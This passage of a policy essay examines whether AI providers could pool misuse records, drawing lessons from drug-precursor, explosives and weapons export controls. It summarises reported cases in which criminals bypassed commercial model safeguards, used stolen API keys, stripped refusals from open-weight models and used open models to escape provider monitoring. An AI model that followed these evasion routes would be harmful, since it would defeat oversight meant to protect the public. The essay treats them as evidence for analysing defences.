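EvilTokens is probably the best recorded case for pooling. If Groq had identified the account and shared its payment details, OpenAI might have found the customer behind the translations. Groq could also have stopped the most harmful part alone. EvilTokens seems to have given its buyers real uplift, and they needed no knowledge of AI to use it. It stayed online after the security company Sekoia exposed it, and kept adding AI features.

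Criminals also use other people's accounts. Anthropic investigated a group of data thieves who stole their victims' AI keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model. The group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Check Point describes another operation that collected keys for at least eight AI services. If providers pooled records by customer, they would add requests made with a stolen key to the victim's record, and might flag the victim for the thief's activity.

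New accounts cause a similar problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes automated systems that register one account after another to get anonymous access to the better models. The report also covers an attack tool that Google is highly confident criminals developed with AI. The tool used a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to the software's maintainers, to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration program. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it is unclear whether any provider received their requests.

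With a pool, Google could have asked other companies to search their logs for work on that program, but they would have found nothing if the criminals had used a model on their own computer. A control at the point of harm may have prevented the attack. Google found the tool before the criminals had used it widely and worked with the program's maker to deal with the flaw.

Criminals can also exaggerate how independent they are of the large AI companies. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its makers marketed to criminals as an independent AI model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards the makers had bypassed. At least one commercial provider was therefore receiving requests that the buyers probably thought it couldn't see.

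### How much the models helped

The 2026 cases suggest more uplift than the ones OpenAI described in October 2025. In OpenAI's three cyber cases, users gained no new offensive ability and mostly wanted to write messages and code faster. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attacks. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

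Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth, so by this measure an attacker can gain a lot without learning any new technique. This is a sensible way to judge an attack, but it requires estimating what the attacker would have done without AI, and no comparison group exists. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so the difference between the two companies' reports reflects better models and, to an unknown extent, the choice of cases.

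In September 2026, Google's researchers described the use of agents in attacks as an incremental shift and said they had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously.

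None of these figures separates the benefit of using several models from the benefit of using one good one. Laboratory experiments can, and in 2024 Jones and colleagues found that combinations of models produced several kinds of harmful output at much higher rates than either model alone. The recorded cases are consistent with this result, but they can't show how often combining models makes a difference outside a laboratory.

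### Models that nobody can monitor

The best open-weight models are about 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, according to estimates from 2024 and 2025 cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). If a closed model can do something dangerous in January and an open one catches up nine months later, people who want that ability need to go through a provider only until October.

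There may be no such period for easier work. The models the Chinese teams reportedly tried were well behind the frontier, but they could write social media posts. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field. Harmless answers from a provider's model can therefore add to what an unmonitored model can do.

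When people run a model themselves, its developer receives none of their requests. They can also remove its safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that people have modified thousands of open-weight language models specifically for this purpose.

Developers can't correct an open-weight model after release either. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and returned everyone to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

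On the criminal forums that Check Point follows, one user recommended running open models to avoid monitoring, while another argued that commercial models work well and that their restrictions are easy to remove. More skilled attackers use both, turning to open models when a commercial one refuses. The recorded cases don't show what share of the harm comes from models on private computers, and no AI provider's records could show it.

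### Harmful models that survive a ban

Most people get open-weight models from websites that host them, and those sites can refuse to carry a model. Wang, Xu and Lin (*Monet*, 2026) studied how well such refusals work for image generators. They searched eight sites and found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that the main sites forbid or restrict. They counted each version and each copy on another site separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

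About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, some of which are legal in some countries. But the count also included 935 models for imitating real people and 1,105 in a category for minors in sexual contexts. GPT-5 sorted the models by their descriptions, so the figures measure what developers advertised, not what users made. The most popular model had more than 19 million downloads.

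Hosting sites had copied 40.76% of the models from one another. In April 2025 Civitai, the largest source, tightened its rules, and the next day many models moved to an archive site that publishes no content policy. The researchers found 997 models there that Civitai had already removed. These were 12% of the harmful models in the archive and about 4% of all those in the study.

Wang and colleagues conclude that moderation limited to one platform is inadequate and recommend that sites share information. This should be easier than pooling records of AI customers, because a site could compare file hashes to recognise a model that another site had banned, without knowing anything about the person who uploaded it. But a small change to the file would defeat an exact match, and the sites would first have to agree on what to ban.

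Much of the archive also depends on one mainstream company, Hugging Face, which runs a large hosting site. The archive linked to 3,820 model files there, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports to find forbidden material, but about 80% of the collections containing these files had no description or an empty one, so users had little to alert them to the contents. Removing the files would break many of the archive's links, but people who had already downloaded a model would still have it.

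Wang and colleagues found software projects for sexual role-play that paired one of these image models with an open language model modified to remove its refusals. At least one project included characters portrayed as minors. If a user runs both models at home, no AI provider receives any requests.

### What misuse reports leave out

Like Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the published cases cover only what companies catch, so they are a poor guide to how common each method is. Suppose there were 100 harmful operations, and the chance that a provider caught and reported one depended on how it worked. The figures below are invented:

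| Where the operation used AI | Operations | Share reported | Cases in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Several providers | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Only its own computers | 20 | 0% | 0 |

Someone who read all the reports would conclude that 25 of 31 operations (81%) used a single provider, when the true share was half. They would also find no operations that relied entirely on private computers, although one in five did. Nobody can correct the published numbers for this bias, because the real detection rates are unknown.

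OpenAI learned of the Chinese programme's local models only because someone involved used ChatGPT to edit reports about them. A more careful official would have left no trace at OpenAI. Even a good investigation may be limited to the company's own records, so an operation that used several providers can look as if it used one. OpenAI, for example, couldn't identify the service used to make the Stop News videos.

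Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its examples are not typical misuse, and companies are more likely to publish an unusual combination of models than another routine scam, which could make combined harms look more common than they are. OpenAI and Google have an interest in reporting that their models added nothing new or weren't involved, although that doesn't make such findings wrong. Offenders' own claims are unreliable too. The Chinese official may have exaggerated the programme's success to impress superiors, and OpenAI warns that it couldn't verify the earnings that scammers described in their prompts.

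Evidence from attackers' servers avoids some of these problems because it can include work done with any model. The records of the Mexican breach showed both companies' models in use, which neither company's logs alone would have shown. But researchers usually get such records only when an attacker is careless. Check Point Research found that every operation in its digest was discovered through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences.

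## Whether a list of parts can keep up, judged by drug and explosives precursors

Published cases of AI misuse go back only a few years and leave out everyone the companies failed to catch. Governments have a much longer record with chemicals, having tracked the ingredients of illegal drugs under a common treaty since 1988, while traffickers have looked for substitutes and split up their purchases. If lists of dangerous components can't keep up with substitution in chemistry, they will probably struggle with AI too.

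### How drug precursor control works

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, to which 191 states are parties, regulates drug precursors under Article 12 and lists them in two tables. Table I mostly contains substances that become part of the drug. Table II, which is under lighter controls, mostly contains solvents and acids. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent experts, recommends additions, and member states vote on them in the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs. According to INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment frequently used in the illicit manufacture* (2025), the two tables held 51 chemicals by December 2024.

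Many of these chemicals have lawful buyers, so governments let the trade continue and watch for diversion, the movement of a chemical from lawful trade to a drug laboratory. Sellers must report suspicious orders. Governments can also ask to be notified before a Table I chemical is shipped to them, and the exporting government must then notify them. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked. Officials in the importing country can check whether the buyer has a permit and the amount makes sense, and object if something is wrong. UN News (2026) reported that more than 190 countries and territories monitored over 34,000 planned shipments this way in 2025.

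Importing governments objected to 8% of the notices sent in the year to November 2024. Most objections were about paperwork, and most of those shipments later went ahead, so the figure is a poor measure of how much diversion the notices prevent. Individual cases are more informative. In March 2025 a notice led authorities to stop 3 tons of a fentanyl precursor that had been on the list for only three months. INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that traffickers could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl from it.

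The notices can also fail. In January 2024 France notified Libya of a shipment of 500 kg each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two medicines used to make methamphetamine. INCB made inquiries because the order was large and both companies seemed to be new to this trade. Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected in time. But the French authorities had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from Libya's health ministry, that confirmed the order. The shipment never reached Libya, and there is no record of it leaving the EU.

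Governments also tell INCB how much of certain chemicals their industries need each year, so that exporters can recognise an excessive order. Romania's estimate for raw ephedrine rose from 1 ton in 2021 to over 8 tons in 2022. In 2023 police in four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine from medicines supplied by a Romanian company, and Romania then cut its estimate to zero. INCB thinks the company's orders may explain the earlier rise. A licence or an official estimate is a weak safeguard when the approved buyer works with the traffickers.

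For chemicals outside the two tables, INCB keeps a watch list of substances that illicit drug makers use. Only governments can see it, according to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. Governments may notify each other of shipments of chemicals outside the tables, but the treaty doesn't require them to. In the first two years of this voluntary system, 15 exporting governments sent almost 1,700 notices, while 65 sent about 34,400 in a single year for chemicals in the tables.

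INCB learns which chemicals to add mainly from reports of seizures. Every state must report once a year on what it seized, including unlisted chemicals, and on how traffickers obtained it. Only 81 states reported by the June 2024 deadline. By November, 115 had reported, but only 33 had explained how the chemicals were diverted. Police and customs officers can also share individual incidents through an online platform as they happen, which is a faster way to learn about a new substitute.

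### Chemicals made to stay off the list

Officers reported more than 500 incidents on that platform in the year to November 2024, involving 147 substances. Only 18 of these were under international control, and another 38 were on the watch list. An official who checked only for listed chemicals would therefore have overlooked most of what drug makers were buying. But the unlisted substances included many ordinary industrial chemicals that nobody would want to restrict, so the figures don't show that traffickers have replaced most of the listed ones.

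Some unlisted substances are made only to get round the list. INCB calls these designer precursors and defines them as close chemical relatives of controlled precursors, usually with no recognised lawful use. Two designer precursors of ecstasy came under international control in November 2019. In 2023 governments reported seizing less than 2.5 tons of those two, but more than 42 tons of a close relative that wasn't yet listed. Traffickers had largely given up the listed chemicals, as the Commission intended, but they could still make ecstasy.

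In March 2024 the Commission tried to anticipate traffickers' next variants by listing them in groups. It added two fentanyl precursors and 16 designer precursors from two chemical families, which enlarged the tables by more than half. But it named each of the 16 individually. China went further and controlled every member of both families, including variants that nobody has yet sold. Canada similarly extended its controls on a fentanyl precursor to the chemical's derivatives and analogues. A new variant from either family may therefore be outside the UN list but still be controlled in China.

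Listing a whole family works well for designer precursors because almost nobody has a lawful reason to buy them. INCB found no known legitimate uses and no regular trade for any of the 16. A family rule would be much harder to justify for the common acids and solvents that drug makers also need. INCB recommends watching for suspicious orders of those chemicals instead.

The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) reports in *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) that EU seizures of drug-making chemicals fell from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024, not far above the past decade's average of about 54 tonnes a year. EUDA attributes the fall to the new listings. They may well have contributed, but they covered only part of 2024, since the EU's own controls began in June and the UN's in December. The amount seized also depends on how hard the police look for them.

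Other figures suggest that drug makers didn't run short. European police dismantled 59 ecstasy laboratories in 2024, up from 36 in 2023, and 110 amphetamine laboratories, up from 93. EUDA still describes drug availability as high.

By November 2024 INCB hadn't heard of any new substitute for the amphetamine precursors in the March listing. EUDA's preliminary data for 2025 include at least two, and Spain alone seized 2 tonnes of them. The listing may have given the authorities about a year. That delay was of some use, since producers had to find a new chemical, a factory willing to make it and a way to ship it. But the authorities then had to start again with the new substitutes, which EUDA planned to assess during 2026.

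Official procedures take about as long. The Commission's March 2024 vote took legal effect only in December, because additions apply 180 days after the UN formally notifies governments. The EU has added nine more chemicals, mostly used to make synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants. The EUDA assessed them in 2025 (EUDA, 2026), and the controls began on 18 September 2026.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) is meant to shorten this delay. It would merge two existing laws. According to eucrim's *Fight against Drugs*, it would also speed up the listing of new substances, ban certain designer precursors and require governments to report significant seizures in real time. EUDA expects the law to allow bans on whole families of substances, with a possible exception for research. The proposal is also meant to reduce paperwork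 for companies and national authorities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June 2026 it still needed approval from the Council and Parliament.

### What happened when two suppliers closed

Seizures and laboratory counts are indirect measures. It matters more whether people take fewer drugs and come to less harm when producers lose their ingredients. The economists Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied an unusually clear case. In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. The interruption was so sudden that the researchers could compare California records from the months before and after it, covering drug prices and purity, hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests.

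| Outcome | Change after the closure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. The study found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime. A before-and-after comparison can't completely rule out other causes, but it's hard to think of another event that would have cut purity so far and so quickly.

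The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* calls the benefits useful but rather fleeting, though eighteen months with far fewer people in hospital is still a considerable benefit. Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, quotes the study's conclusion that the action succeeded because very few companies supplied the ingredients, and that it might be hard to repeat for drugs with more scattered sources. Once producers had found other suppliers, the DEA could no longer cut them off in a single place.

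### Buyers who went from shop to shop

Pharmacies were one of those other sources. They sold pseudoephedrine, a common cold remedy, and by the early 2000s thousands of small American laboratories were using it to make methamphetamine. The official count of laboratory incidents peaked at 24,155 in 2004 (Hosier, 2013, *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*). The DEA could not close every pharmacy, and millions of people wanted the medicine for colds.

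Congress instead limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. *Department of Justice, Drug Enforcement Administration* (2006), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, describes the rule, which also requires records of most sales.

At first each shop kept its own records, so a customer could buy the maximum at one pharmacy and then go to another, where the cashier couldn't know about the first sale. AI providers have the same problem when a user splits a task among them. Many states responded with a shared electronic log. By the time of GAO's 2013 study, 17 of the 19 states with electronic tracking had adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*. The pharmacy enters the customer's identity document before the sale, and the system blocks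 the sale if the customer's total purchases at all participating shops would exceed the limit.

The log worked as intended. In Texas it blocked sales of 82,000 boxes containing 209,000 grams, the most of any state, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). But producers split their purchases another way, by recruiting groups of people who each bought the legal amount at several shops and handed over the boxes, a practice known as smurfing. GAO found that a box costing $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100, so recruits were easy to find.

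Ten recruits can buy 90 grams in a month without any of them breaking the limit. The three kinds of control deal with this quite differently:

| How the producer splits purchases | Separate shop records | Shared log | Prescription required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person visits ten shops | Not detected | Blocked at the limit | Needs a prescription |
| Ten people each buy the legal amount | Not detected | Not blocked | Each needs a prescription |

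GAO compared laboratory incidents in Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee, where electronic tracking had been in place longest. It concluded in 2013 that the logs helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of incidents. Tennessee's comptroller later reached a similar conclusion, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production*, which reports that numbers remained high two years after the state joined NPLEx. Once police had identified one member of a group, though, they could use the logs to find other purchases and sometimes the laboratory.

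The purchase limits seem to have worked better, at least for a while. Laboratory incidents fell to 6,951 in 2007. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used differences in when states restricted these medicines to estimate that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. But incidents rose again, to 15,314 in 2010. The Office of Justice Programs, in its summary of GAO's report, attributes the increase to new production methods and new ways of getting pseudoephedrine, including smurfing.

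Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription instead, and GAO found that this appeared to reduce laboratory incidents. A producer could still recruit ten strangers, but each would have to persuade a doctor. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker agree that prescription rules can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on methamphetamine prices and think use is unlikely to change much, because production may move to another state. Fewer laboratories still means fewer fires and less toxic waste in people's homes, even if use stays the same.

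Requiring prescriptions has that benefit, but it also makes honest patients visit a doctor. A study backed by the medicine manufacturers' trade association estimated that prescriptions nationwide would cut use of these products by 83% and leave about 60 million people without treatment for colds or allergies. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in a high estimate, but the inconvenience is real. New Zealand dropped its prescription requirement in April 2024, and customers there now consult a pharmacist, who records their name and address.

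NPLEx is a very favourable test of pooling, because the shops all sell the same substance, count it in grams and match buyers by an official identity document. The log still didn't reduce the number of laboratories, because the people buying the boxes weren't the people using them. AI providers that shared verified identities would face the same weakness, since a person who recruited ten account holders would appear in the shared records as ten ordinary customers. Providers could look for links between those customers, as Anthropic did with the copying campaigns, but a limit on each person would not reveal those links.

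### Explosives precursors in the EU

The EU's rules on explosives precursors rely more on what the seller notices. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides chemicals that can be used in homemade explosives into two groups. The public may not buy or possess chemicals in the more dangerous group above set concentrations. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, the limit is 12%. Anyone can still buy weaker products, so most households don't notice the rule.

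A member state may license people to buy somewhat stronger products, up to a second limit that no licence can exceed. The authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it and whether they have a criminal record. Businesses don't need a licence, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep a record of these details for 18 months.

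Chemicals in the second group have so many everyday uses that anyone may buy them in any strength. Sellers of both groups must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. Grounds for suspicion include a customer who can't explain what the product is for, refuses to prove their identity or insists on paying in cash. Another is an order for an unusual combination of chemicals. This is one of the few rules that address combined harm directly, but it works only when the customer buys the combination from the same seller.

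Online marketplaces have to report too, even though they don't own or ship the goods. They must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and a marketplace that hosts hundreds of sellers may be able to notice a combination of purchases that no single seller would. An AI company that hosts many developers' products, or a cloud company that offers several providers' models, is in a similar position.

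It's hard to tell how many attacks these rules have prevented. An earlier EU law with similar concentration limits had applied since 2014, and the attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 still made their own explosives. That law let member states choose a weaker system in which buyers only had to register, and the 2019 regulation removed that option. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026, but bombings are so rare that even a careful evaluation could not measure the effect the way Dobkin and Nicosia did with thousands of hospital admissions.

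Suspicious orders are easier to study than attacks that never happened, but a rise in reports of them is hard to interpret. Sellers may have become more alert, more people may be trying to buy the chemicals, or nervous shop staff may be reporting legitimate buyers such as gardeners and hairdressers.

### What carries over to AI

Most chemical controls depend on quantity. A laboratory uses up its ingredients and has to buy more, which is why closing two suppliers had such a large effect and why a limit of 9 grams a month makes sense. Text isn't used up, so someone who obtains a useful answer or program can keep it and give copies to a thousand other people. Rationing it by the month would achieve very little. Controls on text would have to prevent the first disclosure, whereas a drug regime could let through the first box from every pharmacy and still count as strict.

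Some uses of AI are more like a chemical supply. An attacker who relies on a hosted model for each stage of a break-in needs the provider's computers throughout the operation. Closing the account interrupts the work until the attacker finds another supplier, much as the DEA interrupted methamphetamine production. Listing is therefore more likely to work against agents that do sustained work on a provider's computers than against information that someone needs only once.

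Chemicals also have to be shipped, so customs officers can open a container and test what's inside, and an importing government has some time to object before the goods arrive. An AI provider's answer reaches a customer abroad in seconds. The closest equivalent to a notice before export is a check before the provider grants access to a model, since that is the last point at which anyone can easily refuse. Such checks can be fooled. In the Libyan case, a forged permit and a convincing email were enough to release a ton of material, and AI now makes both easier to produce.

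Listing a family instead of a single item is appealing for AI because people can reword a forbidden request even more easily than a chemist can alter a molecule. But a chemist can tell from a substance's structure whether it belongs to a listed family. No comparable test exists for requests or answers, so a provider would have to rely on a classifier to sort them by meaning. Classification mistakes matter more when the family includes things that people want for honest purposes. The 16 designer precursors had no lawful market, but very few AI capabilities lack one.

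Delay is probably the most serious problem. The UN took almost nine months to bring a list into force after voting on it, and traffickers had new substitutes within about a year. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones about as quickly, so a treaty that listed AI capabilities at the same speed could take effect just as people became able to run models with those capabilities on their own computers. A provider can change its own list in a day, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier after the Amazon report. That is a good reason for the law to set out what companies have to achieve and let them update the details.

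The market for the most capable AI is concentrated, as the precursor market was in 1995. A few companies run the leading models, so a restriction they all adopted could quickly have a large effect. But the recovery of the methamphetamine market suggests that the effect would not last, because buyers would keep looking for another supplier.

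## Whether rules on intended use can fill the gaps, judged by weapons-related trade

Drug precursor lists fail when traffickers switch to an unlisted chemical. For chemical weapons, governments have tried to avoid this problem by prohibiting a purpose and using lists mainly to decide where to look for violations. AI usage policies that forbid fraud similarly prohibit a purpose. Weapons-related trade shows how well such a rule works when it depends on sellers who don't know what their customers will do.

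### Weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has been in force since 1997, and almost every country has joined it. Article II counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

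Thiodiglycol shows why purpose matters. *Chemical weapons a guide*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes it as a precursor of sulphur mustard that is also widely used as a solvent in inks. A drum of it in an ink factory is an ordinary industrial chemical, but the same drum counts as a chemical weapon under the treaty if somebody buys it to make mustard. Quantity can help to tell the two buyers apart. An ink maker that normally uses two tonnes a year would have to explain an order for two hundred.

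The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, and thiodiglycol is in the second. The schedules direct inspections and other checks, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex published by the OPCW (2019). An unlisted chemical is therefore covered as soon as someone intends to use it as a weapon. The 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, broke the treaty even though the agent came from the Novichok group, which was added to the schedules only in 2020.

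OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the definition also counts each component of a chemical weapon as a weapon, even if the components are unassembled and in different places.

That settles the legal question but doesn't help anyone discover the purpose. An inspector can visit an ink factory and compare the thiodiglycol it received with the ink it produced. An AI provider has no comparable way to check what a customer did with a paragraph of text.

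### The Australia Group's lists and mixtures

In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but these differed from one country to the next, and buyers soon tried to get round them. According to the United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), 15 countries and the European Commission met in June 1985 to align their controls. The resulting Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the Commission. Its decisions are not legally binding, so each member must apply them through its own laws.

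The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) contains 91 chemical weapons precursors. It gives a Chemical Weapons Convention schedule number for only 40 of them. The others include sodium fluoride, an ingredient in some toothpastes. The list can include substances with large lawful markets because a licensing authority can allow ordinary sales and refuse suspicious ones.

Mixtures are harder to regulate. If only the pure chemical needed a licence, a buyer could order it mixed with something else and separate it later, but requiring a licence for any mixture with a trace of the chemical would burden exporters of ordinary products with pointless paperwork. The group agreed in May 1994 to set thresholds by weight, according to the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal. The early rule left solvent out of the calculation to stop buyers from extracting useful amounts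 from a diluted product.

Suppose a drum holds 20 kg of thiodiglycol, 20 kg of dye and 60 kg of solvent. Thiodiglycol is 20% of the total weight but 50% of the weight without solvent. With a 30% threshold, the drum would need a licence only if the solvent is left out of the calculation. The US list entry reproduced in Kansas State University's *ECCN 1C350* applies a 30% threshold to mixtures containing precursors on the convention's second schedule.

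The Australia Group has a similar rule for equipment. Under its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), exporters should not be able to avoid controls by putting a controlled part inside an uncontrolled product, if the part is the product's main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. US rules on firearms deal with assembly more directly. Under eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), a kit of gun parts gets the same classification as its most restricted part, and a complete gun in pieces counts as a gun.

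These rules all apply to a whole kit as well as its parts, but only when one exporter ships everything together. If someone buys the parts from three companies, none of them ships the whole kit. An agent that calls several tools is closer to a kit shipped by one exporter, if whoever runs the agent can see all the calls.

### What a seller has to know

No list covers everything that could help to make a weapon, so many countries also have catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. The EU's version is in Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021). It covers items for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that someone exported illegally. An exporter's duties depend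 on what it knows:

| What the exporter knows | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| The authorities have told it that the item is or may be for a forbidden use | Get a licence |
| It is aware that the item is for a forbidden use | Notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence |
| It has grounds to suspect a forbidden use | Get a licence, but only if its country has adopted this rule |

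According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 16 of the 27 member states had adopted the rule on suspicion by May 2026, though Belgium had done so only in part. Germany, France and the Netherlands had not adopted it. A buyer with a weak cover story may therefore have a better chance in one EU country than in another.

US export rules also cover sellers who deliberately avoid learning the facts. Under the rules, as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. The authorities can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them.

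The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these rules, explains how to apply them in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. A seller can generally rely on what the customer says unless there are warning signs. If there are, it must ask questions, and it should refuse the sale or take the matter to BIS if the answers don't resolve the doubt. It must not tell its sales staff to stop customers from mentioning what a product is for. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a firm needs a way to get warnings to someone who can act on them.

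Many of the warning signs are mismatches. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer wants an expensive machine but turns down the usual installation and training. Another is an order for enough parts to service a hundred military items, when the seller knows the destination country has only two. A seller can notice that the buyer's explanation doesn't fit the order without knowing how the buyer would build a weapon.

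The government can also supply the missing knowledge, so that the exporter doesn't have to work out the buyer's purpose for itself. Under rules published by the US Bureau of Export Administration, officials could tell an individual exporter that it needed a licence to send specified items to specified customers, because there was an unacceptable risk that the items would end up in a weapons programme. Its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), later clarified that such a notice also applies to goods already on their way.

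A warning from anyone else has a less certain effect. In one case, the government's charges relied on an outside tip-off to an exporter. A blog post by GW Thompson Law about the case questions whether a message the exporter may never have read is enough to prove that it knew its actions were illegal.

Governments also share their decisions with each other. If one Australia Group member refuses to license an export, the others agree to consult it before they license an essentially identical sale to the same customer. This "no undercut" policy stops a refused buyer from trying the next country, much as pooling is meant to stop a banned customer from moving to another AI provider. But the policy doesn't cover refusals under catch-all controls, for which the group only encourages members to share information. EU law requires member states to take account of each other's refusals even for unlisted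 items.

### How the Khan network divided the work

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to a uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and knowledge of the firms that made their parts. Pakistan bought what it needed from many of those firms. A Dutch company sold Pakistan thousands of hardened steel tubes against the advice of Dutch officials. The company didn't need a licence because the tubes weren't on the control list. A catch-all control would have let the officials require one.

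Buyers for Pakistan ordered electrical inverters from a British factory in 1978, saying they were for a textile mill. The claim was believable because textile mills use inverters. Britain tightened its controls after the real purpose became known.

Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They tried to supply Libya with a complete enrichment plant and spread the manufacturing over several countries. Some suppliers knew far more than others about what they were making.

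Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company known as SCOPE, machined 14 types of centrifuge part and shipped them to Dubai. Malaysian police concluded that its staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work for the network and, according to the police, took back the technical drawings once each part was finished. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electrical equipment, also through Dubai. The owner of one workshop said he hadn't known the goods were for Libya. In South Africa, an engineering firm built a large system of pipes for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and removing it. Gerhard Wisser, the businessman who arranged that order, pleaded guilty to nuclear-related charges in 2007.

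A machinist could therefore work on the project in good faith, while a few middlemen knew what everything was for. A warning-sign rule might have helped with SCOPE, which was making precision parts to someone else's drawings for a customer in Dubai. But many honest contract manufacturers do the same kind of work, and Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports until 2010.

Intelligence work exposed the whole network. American and British agencies spent years following the people involved and had sources inside it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found containers of centrifuge parts from SCOPE. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programmes and then let inspectors see what it had bought, which allowed investigators to trace the suppliers. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

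I can't find much in this history to suggest that better-informed suppliers would have exposed the network by themselves.

Most of the suppliers had only one piece and a plausible explanation for it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls on weapons-related materials. This left the network fewer places to work without a licence, but each supplier still depended on what the customer told it.

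### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Russia's war against Ukraine is a harder test, because governments know what the goods are for and have told the sellers. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a Common High Priority List of the items Russia most needs for its weapons. The list has 50 customs codes, starting with integrated circuits. Companies are supposed to be especially careful about who buys these goods.

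Foreign components still reach Russian weapons makers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia launched on the night of 5 October 2025 contained 102,785 foreign-made components, or about 187 each. They came from companies in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere. The total includes Chinese parts, and Ukraine has an interest in publicizing the problem, but investigators have been finding Western chips in the wreckage of Russian weapons since 2022.

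Few of these chips go straight from the manufacturer to Russia. A manufacturer typically sells to a distributor, which sells to a trader in a country that hasn't joined the sanctions, such as China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. That trader, or another one further along, sends the chips to Russia. The manufacturer may have checked its own customer properly and still know nothing about the third or fourth sale. Many of these chips are also used in washing machines and cars, so an order for several thousand isn't suspicious in itself.

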